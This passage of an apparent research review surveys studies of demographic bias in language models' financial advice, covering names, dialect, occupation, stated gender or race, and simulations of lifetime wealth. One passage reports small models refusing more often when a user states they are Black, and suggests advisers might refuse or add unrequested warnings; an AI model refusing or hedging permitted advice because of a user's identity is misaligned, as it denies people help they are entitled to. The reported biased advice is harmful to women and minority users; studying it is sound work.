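GPT-4o assigned men far more money than women when it had to guess, but scored the two sexes alike when it had 16 facts and a formula. This contrast with the Indian results is consistent with the model creating most of the gap when it fills in missing facts. The tasks differ in too many other ways to prove this, but the one-word gender experiment also fits, since the gap there shrank when the model had more detailed information about the investor.

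The University of Zurich's *LLM's in Risk Profiling* (2025) summarizes a study in which Thorsten Hens and Trine Nordlie asked bankers at one Swiss bank to rate the risk appetite of ten clients on a five-point scale, and had ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard rate each client 16 times. In about half the cases, the bankers' and chatbots' ratings did not differ significantly. Ratings varied more among the bankers than across a chatbot's repeated attempts. But the chatbots tended to apply general rules and miss details specific to a client, so a wrong assumption about a client's group could persist even when the prompt is long.

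### The default investor

If the prompt doesn't describe the person, the model's answer still depends on some default person. Fedyk, Kakhbod and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT and Perception Biases in Investments*, looked for that default by having GPT-4 answer as an investor. They first asked 1,272 Americans to rate stocks, bonds and cash from 1 to 5, then gave GPT-4 the same survey 1,200 times, each time assigning it a gender, an age range and an income range.

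GPT-4 imitated people fairly well when it was assigned an identity. Its average ratings had a correlation of 0.73 with the human ones across eight demographic groups and three types of asset. Women in the survey rated stocks 3.6 on average and men 3.9, and GPT-4 reproduced the direction of that difference. But it rated bonds higher when it played a woman than when it played a man, whereas the women in the survey rated them lower than the men did.

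Fedyk and colleagues then repeated the survey 150 times without assigning GPT-4 an identity. GPT-4 described itself as a woman in 56% of these runs. It always gave itself an income above $54,000 a year, and it gave its age as 39 or older in only nine runs. The researchers also compared each set of ratings with those of different human groups. In 55% of runs, the ratings were closest to those of young, high-income men, who make up less than 15% of the population. In another 28%, they were closest to those of young, high-income women. GPT-4 had described itself as a woman in many of the runs where its ratings were closest to men's.

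The evidence that the default is young and well paid is stronger than the evidence that it is male. The two young, high-income groups account for 83% of the runs, but the split between them depends on small differences in ratings, since men and women in the survey were only 0.3 points apart on stocks.

If the same default affects advice, older and poorer people would lose most by leaving out their details, because the model's assumptions are furthest from their lives. Adding "I am a woman" would also change the advice more than adding "I am a man", because the model already assumes the user is a man. The Indian data cannot be used to test this prediction about gender, because every profile stated one. GPT-4o did show a similar default for caste, treating profiles with no stated caste like those in the General category.

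Cho, Bae and Kim (2026), in *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, found further signs that models assume by default that a person is well off. They gave GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 a risk questionnaire from the American broker Charles Schwab, 100 times for each identity. Five of its seven questions measure risk tolerance, on topics such as investment knowledge and how the person would react to a loss. A higher score means more tolerance for risk.

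| The model's assigned identity | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 (70B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An individual investor (default) | 24.7 | 20.0 | 19.7 |
| In their 20s | 29.9 | 24.1 | 23.3 |
| In their 50s | 19.9 | 21.1 | 15.2 |
| Below-average wealth | 13.2 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| Average wealth | 19.2 | 17.0 | 18.5 |
| Above-average wealth | 29.6 | 31.0 | 30.8 |
| No investing experience | 9.6 | 9.0 | 5.2 |
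| Some investing experience | 24.7 | 20.0 | 23.2 |

All three models scored higher by default than when they played someone of average wealth, although for Llama the difference was small. This may be partly because the default prompt, unlike the one for average wealth, uses the word "investor", which suggests someone with money and experience. GPT-4o's and Gemini's default scores were almost identical to their scores for a person with some investing experience.

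Cho and colleagues did not assign a gender or race, but their results suggest how an assumption about wealth could lead to cautious advice. Changing an investor's wealth from above average to below average cut the risk score by more than half in every model. If a model assumes that a woman or a member of a Scheduled Caste has less money, this association would lead it to assume less appetite for risk too. Under life-cycle theory, having smaller savings with the same pay is no reason to hold less stock. The questionnaire measured how the models portray investors, so whether they advise real users the same way still needs testing.

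### When the model plays the adviser

A model can also take on the identity of the person giving the advice. *Financial advice behavior* (Baeckström and Matkovskyy, 2025) used answers from 190 financial advisers at private banks in Western Europe, who had recommended portfolios to ten fictional clients, choosing from seven that ranged from safest to riskiest. The researchers had GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Flash-Lite advise the same clients. In half of the prompts, they gave the model the identity of one of the human advisers, including age, gender, family, career and personal investments, and told it to ignore any bias from that background. The other prompts did not describe an adviser.

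The human advisers recommended portfolio 3.68 on average. Adding an adviser's identity made GPT-4o's recommendations more cautious, lowering its average from 3.50 to 2.81, but made Gemini's less cautious, raising its average from 2.53 to 3.02.

Gemini's advice also reflected the investments of the adviser it was playing. When that adviser's own investments were riskier by one standard deviation, the odds that Gemini would recommend the riskiest portfolio were 5.6 times as high. GPT-4o showed no such effect. Human advisers showed a weaker one, with odds about 1.5 times as high. A company that gives its chatbot a life story to make it friendlier could therefore change the advice without meaning to, and telling the model to ignore the story may not prevent this.

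The models' low estimates of the clients' risk tolerance help to explain the models' caution. On a five-point scale, the human advisers rated the clients' willingness to take risks at 3.15 on average, and the models rated it between 2.59 and 2.78. Chawla and colleagues had found that models overestimated the risk tolerance of cautious people, as measured by a points system. Both results could occur if models pull their estimates towards the middle. However, the clients here were wealthy, and the human advisers' ratings may not be correct. The advisers held more stock in their own portfolios than their real clients did, and may have overestimated how much risk other people want.

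The experiment cannot show whether an adviser's gender affects a model's answers, because each description changed a dozen or more facts at once. The shift in GPT-4o's average could have come from any of those facts or from the longer prompt.

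## Experiments that only hint at identity: names, dialect and occupation

Experiments that signal identity through a name, a job or a way of writing are closer to ordinary use than ones that add "I am Black" to a prompt. They are also harder to interpret, because each cue conveys other information, some of which might justify different advice.

### What to offer for a used car

Salinas and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a number in 14 situations, such as what to pay for a used car, what salary to offer a lawyer or how likely a candidate was to win an election. Each situation came in three levels of detail, for 42 prompts in total. In the car prompts, the user wants to buy a car from someone called, for example, Jamal Washington or Hunter Becker, and asks how much to offer first. A low offer helps the user at the named seller's expense.

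When the prompt gave no details about the car, GPT-4 suggested an average of $18,718 for sellers with White names and $16,410 for sellers with Black names. Another version identified the car as a 2015 Honda Accord worth $15,000 according to the Kelley Blue Book, an American price guide. The gap then fell from $2,308 to $146.

| What the prompt said about the item | Black names | White names | Difference |
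|---|---|---|---|
| Car, no details | $16,410 | $18,718 | $2,308 |
| Car, with make, model and year | $8,175 | $8,199 | $24 |
| Car, also with a value of $15,000 | $12,315 | $12,461 | $146 |
| House, no details | $351,640 | $348,488 | −$3,152 |
| House, with description, size and city | $275,710 | $302,528 | $26,818 |
| House, also with a value of $500,000 | $449,412 | $449,675 | $263 |

Gender mattered too. For a bicycle with no details, GPT-4 suggested offering $226 to White men and $61 to Black women.

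Salinas and colleagues conclude that a numerical anchor such as the book value removes most gaps, while descriptive details may shrink or widen them. The house prompts show how details can widen a gap. GPT-4's explanations sometimes included the assumption that the White seller lived in a more expensive neighbourhood, which could affect the estimate only when the prompt gave the house's size and city.

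Adding a number to the prompt does not always help, however. GPT-4 gave Black and White candidates for Chicago's city council the same 43% chance of winning until the prompt mentioned that the candidate had raised $300,000. It then gave White candidates 52% and Black candidates 45%. The model has to interpret a fundraising total, whereas a book value is already close to the answer. Pay and savings are more like the fundraising total, so stating them may not stop a model from reacting to a name. A user who mentioned that the standard retirement fund for their age holds 85% in stocks would give the model a figure closer to a book value.

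The audit did not cover investing, but Salinas and colleagues discuss a hypothetical model that gives racial minorities more conservative investment advice. They note that some people might defend this by arguing that low-risk investments suit those with less money. They think such a difference should at least be a deliberate choice that weighs the harms, including stigma. Life-cycle theory gives that defence little support, since it implies that someone with smaller savings and the same pay should usually hold a larger share of those savings in stocks.

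The main results come from a 2023 version of GPT-4. Five other models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, gave similar answers to the purchase prompts, but all of them predate 2025. The closest thing to a retest on newer models is the audit by Vohra and Ravikiran, which found no significant name effect in hiring, lending or medical triage. It could detect a difference of about 0.04 rating points in lending, so it would very likely have detected a gap as large as the one for cars. But its applications contained relevant facts, and GPT-4's gap for cars was largest when the prompt contained none.

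### What else a name reveals

Salinas and colleagues chose first names using surveys by the sociologist S. Michael Gaddis, who had asked Americans which race they associated with various names. They took the 40 names on which people agreed most, ten for each combination of race and gender. To signal race more strongly, they gave everyone with a Black first name the surname Washington and everyone with a White one the surname Becker. The racial gap they measured therefore includes any effect of the two surnames.

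Names also signal class, because parents with different levels of education and income tend to choose different names. A list of distinctively Black names may therefore also suggest a poorer background. *AgentFairBench* (2026) showed four models 30 names, one at a time. The models identified the intended race every time, and none ever associated a White name with lower status. Two of the models also rated Black names as the least familiar, which could separately affect their judgments. The researchers acknowledge that this test is somewhat circular, because a model's associations with a name may come from the same stereotypes that the audit is looking for.

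Names also suggest age, which complicates the results, especially for investment advice. Laurie and Abigail are both on the list of White women's names, but the typical American Laurie is decades older than the typical Abigail. If a prompt leaves out the user's age, a model could reasonably recommend less stock to Laurie. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) had six models choose between pairs of first names to fill a blank in a sentence, and collected 300,000 answers. Gender affected the choices most, followed by age, the name's popularity and race. Forcing a choice between two names reveals associations that might never affect advice to one person, but the ranking is a reason not to treat every name effect as a race effect.

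An audit can deal with part of this problem by stating age, pay and savings in every prompt, and by choosing Black and White names from a range of social backgrounds. But stating those details makes the test less realistic, because it removes some of the guesses a model may make about real users. Knowing whether the model reacted to race or to assumed class also doesn't change the advice that a person called Lakisha received.

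### Nurses, builders and cryptocurrency

Guides to writing prompts often recommend telling the chatbot your profession. In *Implicit bias in LLMs*, Etgar, Oestreicher-Singer and Yahav (2024) tested how GPT-4's financial advice changes when that profession suggests a gender. They sent it 2,400 requests, none of which stated the user's gender. The advice to people in stereotypically female jobs was less risky, focused more on preventing losses, and was more simplified and patronizing.

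Gal Oestreicher-Singer explains in CTech's *The researcher who proved ChatGPT is sexist* that the researchers paired jobs with similar salaries and stated the same salary for both. For instance, a preschool teacher and a construction worker were both 30, earned $41,000 and had $150,000 to invest. Two other pairs were a nurse and a web developer, each earning $76,000, and a senior nurse and an engineering manager, each earning $110,000.

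GPT-4 suggested alternative investments, which are usually riskier, to 20% of users in the female jobs and 44% of those in the male jobs. It was also twice as likely to advise users in the male jobs to start a business. It more often told users in the female jobs to first pay off debts, buy insurance or consult a professional. In ISRAEL21c's *Why is ChatGPT mansplaining finances to women?*, Oestreicher-Singer adds that the suggestions for male jobs included cryptocurrency and peer-to-peer lending. The answers for female jobs were longer and used simpler language and more commands, such as "invest" instead of "consider investing".

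Etgar and Oestreicher-Singer, in *Is Chat-GPT's Financial Advice (Unintentionally) Gender Biased?*, call this implicit bias, meaning bias that arises from "naïve" information about the user. However, a user's job is relevant to financial advice even when salaries are matched, because a teacher and a construction worker can still differ in job security, future raises and career length.

Differences in job security, at least, don't support this objection, because they would justify riskier advice for the preschool teacher, and GPT-4 gave it to the construction worker. Preschool teachers and nurses usually have steadier work than construction workers, whose industry shrinks sharply in recessions, and steadier pay is a reason to hold more stock. Suppose both 30-year-olds expect to earn $41,000 a year for another 35 years. The teacher's pay is worth about $594,000 today if discounted at 6% a year,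 and the construction worker's less secure pay is worth about $455,000 if discounted at 8.5%. If each would hold 15.5% in stocks without future pay, as in the earlier example of the 55-year-old, the teacher should hold about 77% and the construction worker about 62%.

The objection is stronger for the web developer, whose pay may rise faster than a nurse's. Faster growth makes future pay worth more, which justifies holding more stock, although pay in technology also depends more on how the stock market is doing. The advice to start a business also has an innocent explanation, since many builders and developers work for themselves. Cryptocurrency may come up for developers because people who write about software also write about crypto.

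Other differences are hard to justify by occupation. Construction is far more dangerous than teaching, so advice on insurance should have been more common for the construction worker. Nothing in the examples suggests that the teacher had more debt. Education can't explain the simpler language either, because nurses generally need more formal training than construction workers.

Oestreicher-Singer also told CTech that the team had first surveyed men and women about their investment preferences and found no significant difference. This is some evidence against the idea that GPT-4's advice matched what each group wanted. But a survey of men and women in general can't show what nurses and web developers want, and it may have been too small to detect a modest difference.

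With 2,400 answers, a gap between 20% and 44% is far too large to be random variation in GPT-4's replies. The small number of jobs, only three pairs, is a bigger weakness. If the cautious advice depended on quirks of each job unrelated to gender, the job associated with women would still get it in all three pairs one time in eight by chance, however often the researchers repeated the question.

Gender stereotypes probably account for part of the difference, and other associations with the jobs for the rest. Adding "I am a man" to half of the nurses' prompts would help separate the two. If these nurses got the same advice as the others, GPT-4 was responding to the job rather than to an assumed gender. The test could also include secure jobs held mostly by men, such as firefighter, and insecure jobs held mostly by women. It would also need a newer model, since the published results describe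 GPT-4 as it was in 2024 or earlier. Choukhmane and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 adjusts its advice to relevant facts.

### The same sentence in two dialects

In the 1960s, psychologists played listeners recordings of the same speaker using two languages or dialects and asked what kind of person was talking. The listeners believed they were hearing different people, so any difference in their judgments had to come from the language or dialect. This method is called the matched-guise technique.

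*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapted the technique for language models. The research later appeared in *Nature*. It started with 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a translation into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation replaces "be" with "am". In African American English, "be" is a grammatically correct way to mark something that happens regularly.

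The researchers put each version into a sentence such as "A person who says '...' tends to be" and measured how likely the model was to continue with an adjective such as "intelligent" or "lazy". If the probability of "lazy" is 0.3% after the first version and 0.2% after the second, the ratio is 1.5, so the model associates the word more with the first speaker. Averaging such comparisons over many tweets shows which words a model links to the dialect, even though no prompt mentions race.

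The five adjectives that GPT-4 linked most strongly to speakers of African American English were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the researchers asked explicitly about African Americans, the top five included "intelligent" and "brilliant". In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a defendant's tweet, the 12 models tested convicted 68.7% of the time when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. The models also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs.

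Those models are several generations old, but later models have shown the same associations. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model to rate paired tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. All three rated the standard English versions better. The gap was about 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations for how articulate the tweets were and almost zero for determination. The gaps mostly grew when a model saw both versions together, which matters more for ranking job applicants than for a chatbot that answers one customer at a time.

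*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) is more closely related to money because it concerns renting. Ten freely downloadable models completed descriptions of possible tenants, whose statements were in one of four kinds of English. Averaged over the models, negative words were about 3% more likely after African American English than after standard American English, and positive words were about 20% less likely. The negative words whose likelihood rose most included "unstable" and "irresponsible", which describe someone a landlord would not trust to pay the rent.

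The models associated tenants who wrote in Nigerian Pidgin with the words "corrupt" and "lazy", while tenants who wrote in standard Nigerian English did slightly better than the Americans. The models were therefore not reacting to Nigerian identity alone.

These effects are small, and some may reflect confusion more than prejudice. Replacing the tenants' statements with trivial preferences, such as liking red or blue, changed the probabilities almost as much. Nigerian Pidgin made both "reliable" and "unreliable" more likely, and it raised "reliable" more. Abdullah and Orji suggest that models spread their predictions more widely when a text is unfamiliar. They also stress that they measured the probabilities of words, not decisions, so their results cannot show that a tenant would lose a flat, let alone that an investor would get a different portfolio.

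As of 2026, no published study appears to have tested whether dialect changes investment advice. The closest experiment, *An Investigation of Linguistic Biases in LLM-Based Recommendations* (2026), found that models recommended different restaurants and products when the same request was written in Indian English or mixed two languages. Llama 3.1 models were the most sensitive to these changes, and OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models were the least. Different restaurant recommendations may reflect a reasonable guess about taste, but dialect is very little help in judging how much stock an investor should hold.

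### Salary and benefits after a real conversation

People also reveal their identity in ways other than dialect. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) used 8,011 real conversations between chatbots and 1,396 people whose gender, ethnicity and age were on record. They placed each conversation before a new question with fixed wording and compared the answers across groups. They tested Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B.

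In one set of questions, the user described a job offer and their qualifications, and asked what starting salary to request. Both models suggested lower salaries to non-White users than to White users with the same offer. Llama 3 suggested higher salaries to women than to men. The largest average difference was just over $400 a year, or about 0.5% of an $80,000 salary.

In another set of questions, users asked whether they qualified for an American government benefit and supplied the facts needed to decide. Both models were less likely to tell women than men that they were eligible, though the rules did not depend on gender. The correct answer to half of these questions was "no", so answering "yes" less often could prevent some mistakes while causing others. The mistakes it causes are probably worse, because someone wrongly told they don't qualify may never apply.

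This experiment is more realistic than one with invented names, but it can't show what the models reacted to. Some users may have stated their identity in the conversation, and Kearney and colleagues did not check for this. The groups may also have discussed different subjects, especially as some conversations were deliberately about values or controversial topics. The results also aren't about African American English, since the vast majority of the Black participants came from Africa. The safest reading is that an earlier conversation can slightly shift a later answer about money, even when the question contains every relevant fact.

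### Whether training hides only the obvious reactions

GPT-5.2 gave nearly the same investment advice after "I am Black" as after "I am White". This may be because developers have trained models not to react to explicit statements of race without removing the underlying associations, which subtler cues still trigger. If so, the usual audit, which states the user's race explicitly, would miss the bias that affects most users.

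In the best-known evidence for this, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with its successor GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had also trained on human ratings of its answers. On a favorability scale from −2 to 2, the adjectives the models linked to African Americans improved from −0.22 to 1.05 when the group was named. The adjectives linked to the dialect changed little, from −1.15 to −1.03, and that difference could be due to chance. The two models also differed in other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the added training.

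*Aligned but Blind* (2025) has a cleaner design, comparing Llama 3 70B with and without such training. Its explicit prompts asked whether the model agreed with a racial association, and its implicit prompts had the model pair words such as "black" and "white" with good or bad traits. The researchers argue that training increased implicit bias because it made the model less likely to interpret the words as racial. However, pairing words is very different from giving advice, and "black" can also refer only to the colour.

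*Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) also offers some support. It calculated how often models favoured people from various groups minus how often they decided against them. For most of the models, this score was lower when a name suggested the group than when a label stated it.

Other recent results don't fit this hypothesis. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* tested it almost directly by describing patients to 17 models with either a stated race and sex or only a name. The researchers expected names to reveal a bias that labels concealed, but none of the 1,386 comparisons in the larger of their two studies showed a significant difference with either cue after correction for multiple tests. Pain ratings were the same to within one point out of ten. Estimates for decisions about strong painkillers were less precise, and the smaller study could have missed differences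 of about 20 percentage points.

Kondapally and colleagues also tested the hypothesis by telling the models which dialect each tweet was in. They conclude that the label often made the bias worse, but this was clearest when the models compared two tweets side by side. When Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3 rated one tweet at a time, which is closer to an ordinary chat, the label reduced the bias, as the hypothesis predicts.

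Models can also react to an explicit label itself. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) had two small models complete sentences on sensitive topics. The models refused more often when the user claimed to be Black, but almost never when the user wrote in African American English. Training seems to have made these models more sensitive to the label. A model giving financial advice might react to a label by refusing or adding a warning.

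The largest comparison, *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), used names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit labels to signal the same groups in questions about health, salaries and law. According to the pain study's summary, which gives a total of 14.8 million prompts, the cues changed the answers in ways that only partly overlapped. The size and even the direction of the apparent bias depended on the cue, which suggests that "subtle cues" may be too broad a category.

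The hypothesis is therefore plausible for dialect, where the evidence comes mostly from word associations. It looks doubtful for names, at least in recent models that have the relevant facts, and it has not been tested for investment advice. It also cannot be a general rule about identity, since GPT-5.2 recommended slightly less stock after the explicit statement "I am a woman".

### A direct test on one current model

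A researcher could test the hypothesis by asking one model for the same investment advice in several ways. Each request would state the user's age, pay and savings. Some would also signal that the user is Black or White through a label, a name or a dialect, and one would include no racial cue, as a baseline.

The dialect versions need the most care. Many researchers use a program or a language model to rewrite standard English into dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) warns that such artificial text understates the effects of real dialect. It would be better to have speakers of African American English write the requests and other speakers check that the standard versions contain the same financial facts.

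The test also needs a comparison text that is informal or misspelled but not associated with any racial group. If that text lowers the recommended equity share as much as African American English does, the model may be treating casual writing as a sign of inexperience. The researcher should also ask the model, in separate conversations, to guess each writer's race, age and income, because a finding of no gap would mean little if the model had not picked up the cue.

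The hypothesis predicts that the racial gap will be larger with dialect than with labels. Detecting that takes more data than detecting one gap, because chance affects all four averages. The number of answers needed for each version is:

n = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance ÷ difference²

With GPT-5.2's typical variance of 42.25, detecting a difference of 1.8 percentage points between the two gaps takes about 409 answers for each of the four versions, or 1,636 in total. Detecting a difference of 1 point takes 1,325 per version, or 5,300 in total.

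Even a clear result would not prove that safety training had hidden the model's reaction to labels, because the model might never have had one. To find out, researchers would have to run the same requests on a copy of the model from before that training. Outsiders can do that only when a developer releases both versions.

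## Prompts written by real users

Researchers wrote the prompts in most of these experiments, so they also chose which facts each invented person mentioned. Real users decide for themselves what to mention, and men and women may decide differently. Choukhmane and colleagues therefore collected prompts from the public and separately measured how the advice changes with what people write and how it changes with the gender stated in the prompt.

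### From 952 people to 1,000 simulated lives

In the survey, 1,000 American adults each wrote three short texts for an AI adviser. They described their finances, asked how much to spend over the coming year, and asked how to divide their savings between stocks and safer options. The researchers removed 33 people whose answers failed a check for AI-generated text and 15 whose answers were too vague. That left 952 people, 486 women and 466 men. The sample was close to the US population in age, gender and income, but 15% were unemployed, compared with 3% of the population.

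To estimate how the advice would affect wealth over decades, the researchers simulated 1,000 people who start work at 22 with no savings, retire at 65 and die by 90. For each year of a simulated life, the program picks a random prompt written by a respondent of similar age, income and employment status. It inserts the simulated person's figures, as with the 26-year-old in the opening example, gets an answer of up to 200 words from GPT-5.2 and converts it into dollar amounts. The program then adds a year of random events, such as a pay rise, a lost job or a fall in the stock market, before picking the next prompt.

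The prompt changes every year, so no simulated person writes cautiously for life. A real person who always writes cautiously could get cautious advice for 40 years. The simulation can therefore estimate the average gap between groups, but it probably understates how much individuals' outcomes could differ.

Small differences in GPT-5.2's advice last because the model usually recommended where to put new savings and seldom recommended rebalancing, which means buying and selling existing investments to return to a target mix. When the market raised or lowered someone's equity share, it mostly stayed at the new level. A year of cautious advice can therefore keep a person's equity share lower for a long time afterwards.

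### Separating the writer from the label

Of the 952 sets of prompts, 789 (83%) did not reveal the writer's gender, even through words such as "wife" or "mother". Each time the simulation used one of these prompts in the key experiment, the program added either "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to the start, chosen at random. The same woman's prompt could therefore begin with either sentence from one use to the next.

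The researchers then estimated this equation for people of working age:

change in stock-fund share = author effect × (a woman wrote the prompt) + label effect × (the label says "woman") + group average + chance

In symbols, this is:

Y = β_D × A + β_S × L + δ + ε

Y is how much one year's advice changes the percentage of a person's wealth in diversified stock funds. A is 1 if a woman wrote the prompt and 0 if a man did. L is 1 if the label says "woman" and 0 if it says "man". δ is the average for simulated people of similar age, income and employment status, and ε is whatever remains. The author effect, β_D, is the difference between prompts by women and by men that carry the same label. Economists call the author effect the demand side and the label effect, β_S, the supply side.

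The researchers ran the same experiment with the labels "I am Black", "I am Asian" and "I am White", leaving out prompts that mentioned the writer's race. The table gives the effects in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

| Comparison | Author effect | Label effect | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women compared with men | −0.96 (0.15) | −0.54 (0.15) | −1.50 (0.21) |
| Black compared with White | 0.66 (0.21) | 0.03 (0.18) | 0.69 (0.28) |
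| Asian compared with White | −0.65 (0.26) | −0.16 (0.18) | −0.81 (0.31) |

Changing the label on a man's prompt from "man" to "woman" lowered the stock-fund share by 0.54 percentage points. When both were labelled "man", a woman's prompt led to a share 0.96 points lower than a man's. The gap was 1.50 points when each prompt was labelled with its writer's gender. About two-thirds of that 1.50-point gap therefore came from what women and men wrote, and about one-third from the label. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the label's part could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 50%.

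The 26-year-old in the earlier example would have $42,225 after adding a year's savings. The label effect of 0.54 pp would mean $228 less in stock funds, which is about 1.3% of the year's new savings. As a share of new savings, the effect is therefore closer to the 1.8 pp that Foltyn and Olsson found.

The label effect is more certain than the author effect. The simulation used each of the 789 prompts roughly 50 times, and the paper does not state whether the standard errors allow for this. If they don't, the author effect is less certain than it looks, because it is estimated from only a few hundred women and a few hundred men. Reuse should matter much less for the label effect, because the label changed at random from one use to the next. The equation also assumes that the label has the same effect on women's prompts as on men's, which the researchers could have checked by adding one more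 term.

For individual stocks, cryptocurrency and similar assets, the author effect was −0.19 pp and the label effect was practically zero. The results for saving are much less informative. The label "woman" lowered the recommended saving rate by 1.76 pp, with a standard error of 1.64. Anything from a 5 pp reduction to a small increase is therefore plausible.

GPT-5.2 recommended slightly more stock for prompts written by Black respondents than for those written by White respondents, and slightly less for those written by Asian respondents. Only about 100 Black and 60 Asian people took part, so a few unusual prompts could have shifted either difference. Neither race label had a clear effect, though names or dialect might still affect the advice.

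### What the author effect contains

Part of the author effect could also be the model's fault, although the words "demand" and "supply" suggest that only the label effect could be. Suppose a woman and a man have the same finances and goals, but she mentions groceries and he mentions strategy. If GPT-5.2 treats talk of groceries as a sign of caution, the equation counts the resulting gap as an author effect, even though the two people don't differ in any relevant way.

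Some of the author effect is probably justified. The simulation replaced the pay and savings that people mentioned, so women's lower average pay can't explain much of the effect. But the simulation kept other facts, such as rent, debts and children. Women also wrote more about debt and about safe places for cash, such as certificates of deposit, while men wrote more about stocks. Someone who asks about certificates of deposit may well want less risk. Topics can easily produce differences of this size. When a prompt mentioned inflation, recession or the wider economy, the recommended equity share fell by about 2 pp, almost four times the label effect.

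Women got more cautious advice, but not because they wrote less. Each woman's three texts totaled 98 words on average, compared with 95 for men, and about 45% of each group mentioned a dollar amount. To separate the effect of style from that of substance, researchers could rewrite women's prompts in vocabulary typical of men, and men's in vocabulary typical of women, while keeping every fact and stated preference the same.

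Choukhmane told Vereckey that some differences in advice are desirable because men and women differ in life expectancy and income risk. But according to life-cycle theory, women's longer lives do not justify this gap.

The label results cover only GPT-5.2. In the abstract of their March version, Choukhmane and colleagues listed the gender findings as results for both GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. In the July version, they reran the general lifetime advice on Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra, a newer OpenAI model, and got similar results, but they don't report rerunning the label experiment. The average gap across Foltyn and Olsson's 33 models is still the best evidence that the effect is not limited to GPT-5.2.

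### Wealth at age 60

To measure long-run consequences, the researchers repeated the simulation using prompts from only one group at a time. They kept pay, job losses and market returns the same, so only the prompts and GPT-5.2's answers could cause a difference.

| Whose prompts | Difference in wealth at 60 | Average equity share, ages 22 to 60 | Total saved by 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | −$60,000 (−4.1%) | 2.94 pp lower | Almost the same |
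| Lower financial literacy, compared with higher | −$46,000 (−4.1%) | 1.64 pp lower | Higher |
| No AI experience, compared with some | −$100,000 (−5.7%) | 0.43 pp apart | 4.3% lower |

"Lower financial literacy" means less than a perfect score on five standard questions. Of the 952 respondents, 598 fell into this group. AI experience means having used an AI tool for financial advice in the past three months. The dollar amounts and percentages do not all imply the same average wealth, probably because the percentages come from the logarithm of wealth, which gives less weight to the richest people.

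Gender and financial literacy affected wealth mainly through investment, while AI experience affected it almost entirely through saving. *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice* (Blumberg, 2026) attributes part of the literacy gap to people with low financial literacy giving the model less information about their situation. Respondents with three or fewer correct answers wrote 89 words on average, and those with perfect scores wrote 98. The people who most need advice may therefore get less personal advice.

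These gaps are small compared with the effect the advice would have on either group. Respondents held about 30% of their savings in stocks on average, and a third held none. Following GPT-5.2's advice every year would raise the share held in stocks by as much as 40 percentage points at some ages.

Choukhmane and colleagues warn that the label experiment cannot be used to divide the $60,000 wealth gap. Applying the two-thirds and one-third split to that gap would imply that the model's reaction to gender costs women about $20,000. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* (2026), a press release, and Vereckey both divide the gap this way.

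The wealth simulations used the prompts as people had written them, and only 17% of those stated a gender. In the rest, GPT-5.2 could react only to subtler hints. In the label experiment, every prompt stated a gender. The label effect of 0.54 pp also comes from one year's advice, while the gap of 2.94 pp is an average over 38 years in which earlier advice affects later portfolios. No simulated person received the same label every year, so the experiment does not show how the label effect would build up. Simulating whole lives with "I am a woman" in every prompt, then the same lives with "I am a man", would measure this directly.

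### How a gap of 1.8 pp compounds

Suppose a man keeps 61.7% in stocks and a woman keeps 59.9%, the gap that Foltyn and Olsson found, and stocks earn 4% a year more than safe investments. The woman's expected return is then lower by 0.018 × 4%, or 0.072 percentage points a year. Over 40 years, that adds up to about 2.9% of a lump sum.

Exact compounding gives a slightly smaller figure. If safe investments earn 2% a year, $100,000 grows to about $574,600 for the man and $558,900 for the woman, a difference of $15,600 or 2.7%.

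The assumed return on stocks and the pattern of saving both matter. Choukhmane and colleagues used an excess return of 6.4%, based on American data from 1925 to 2006. Most people save gradually, so much of their money is invested for far less than 40 years.

| How the money is invested | Stocks earn 4% more | Stocks earn 6.4% more |
|---|---|---|
| A lump sum, left for 40 years | 2.7% less | 4.3% less |
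| The same amount saved every year for 40 years | 1.7% less | 2.8% less |

The bottom right figure is the closest to the simulation. Scaling it from a gap of 1.8 pp to 2.94 pp gives about 4.6%, close to the simulated 4.1%. Ordinary compounding is therefore enough to explain the difference in wealth between men's and women's prompts. These differences overstate the harm, because the woman also bears less risk.

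### Names in real ChatGPT conversations

Researchers paid the survey respondents to write their own prompts. Researchers can also study requests from ordinary use, which are available in public collections of chatbot conversations, such as WildChat and LMSYS, and in chatbot companies' records. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a large early study from OpenAI, used 1.1 million English prompts that ChatGPT subscribers had sent in late 2023 and early January 2024. Several models each answered the same opening message twice, once as if the user had a typically male name and once as if the user had a typically female name. GPT-4o then judged whether the pair of answers fitted a harmful stereotype.

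Random variation can make a pair of responses look stereotyped. Suppose a model suggests an education project half the time and an engineering project half the time, whatever the user's name. In a quarter of pairs, the woman will get education and the man engineering, and in another quarter the reverse will happen. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtracted the reverse cases from the stereotyped ones, which gives zero in this example.

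The net rate was below 0.1% in a random sample of chats. It was highest in open-ended tasks such as writing a story, where the rate for the oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, exceeded 2%. The judge's ratings matched those of human raters well for gender but less well for race, especially in comparisons of Hispanic and White names. The researchers found no significant difference in the quality of the answers.

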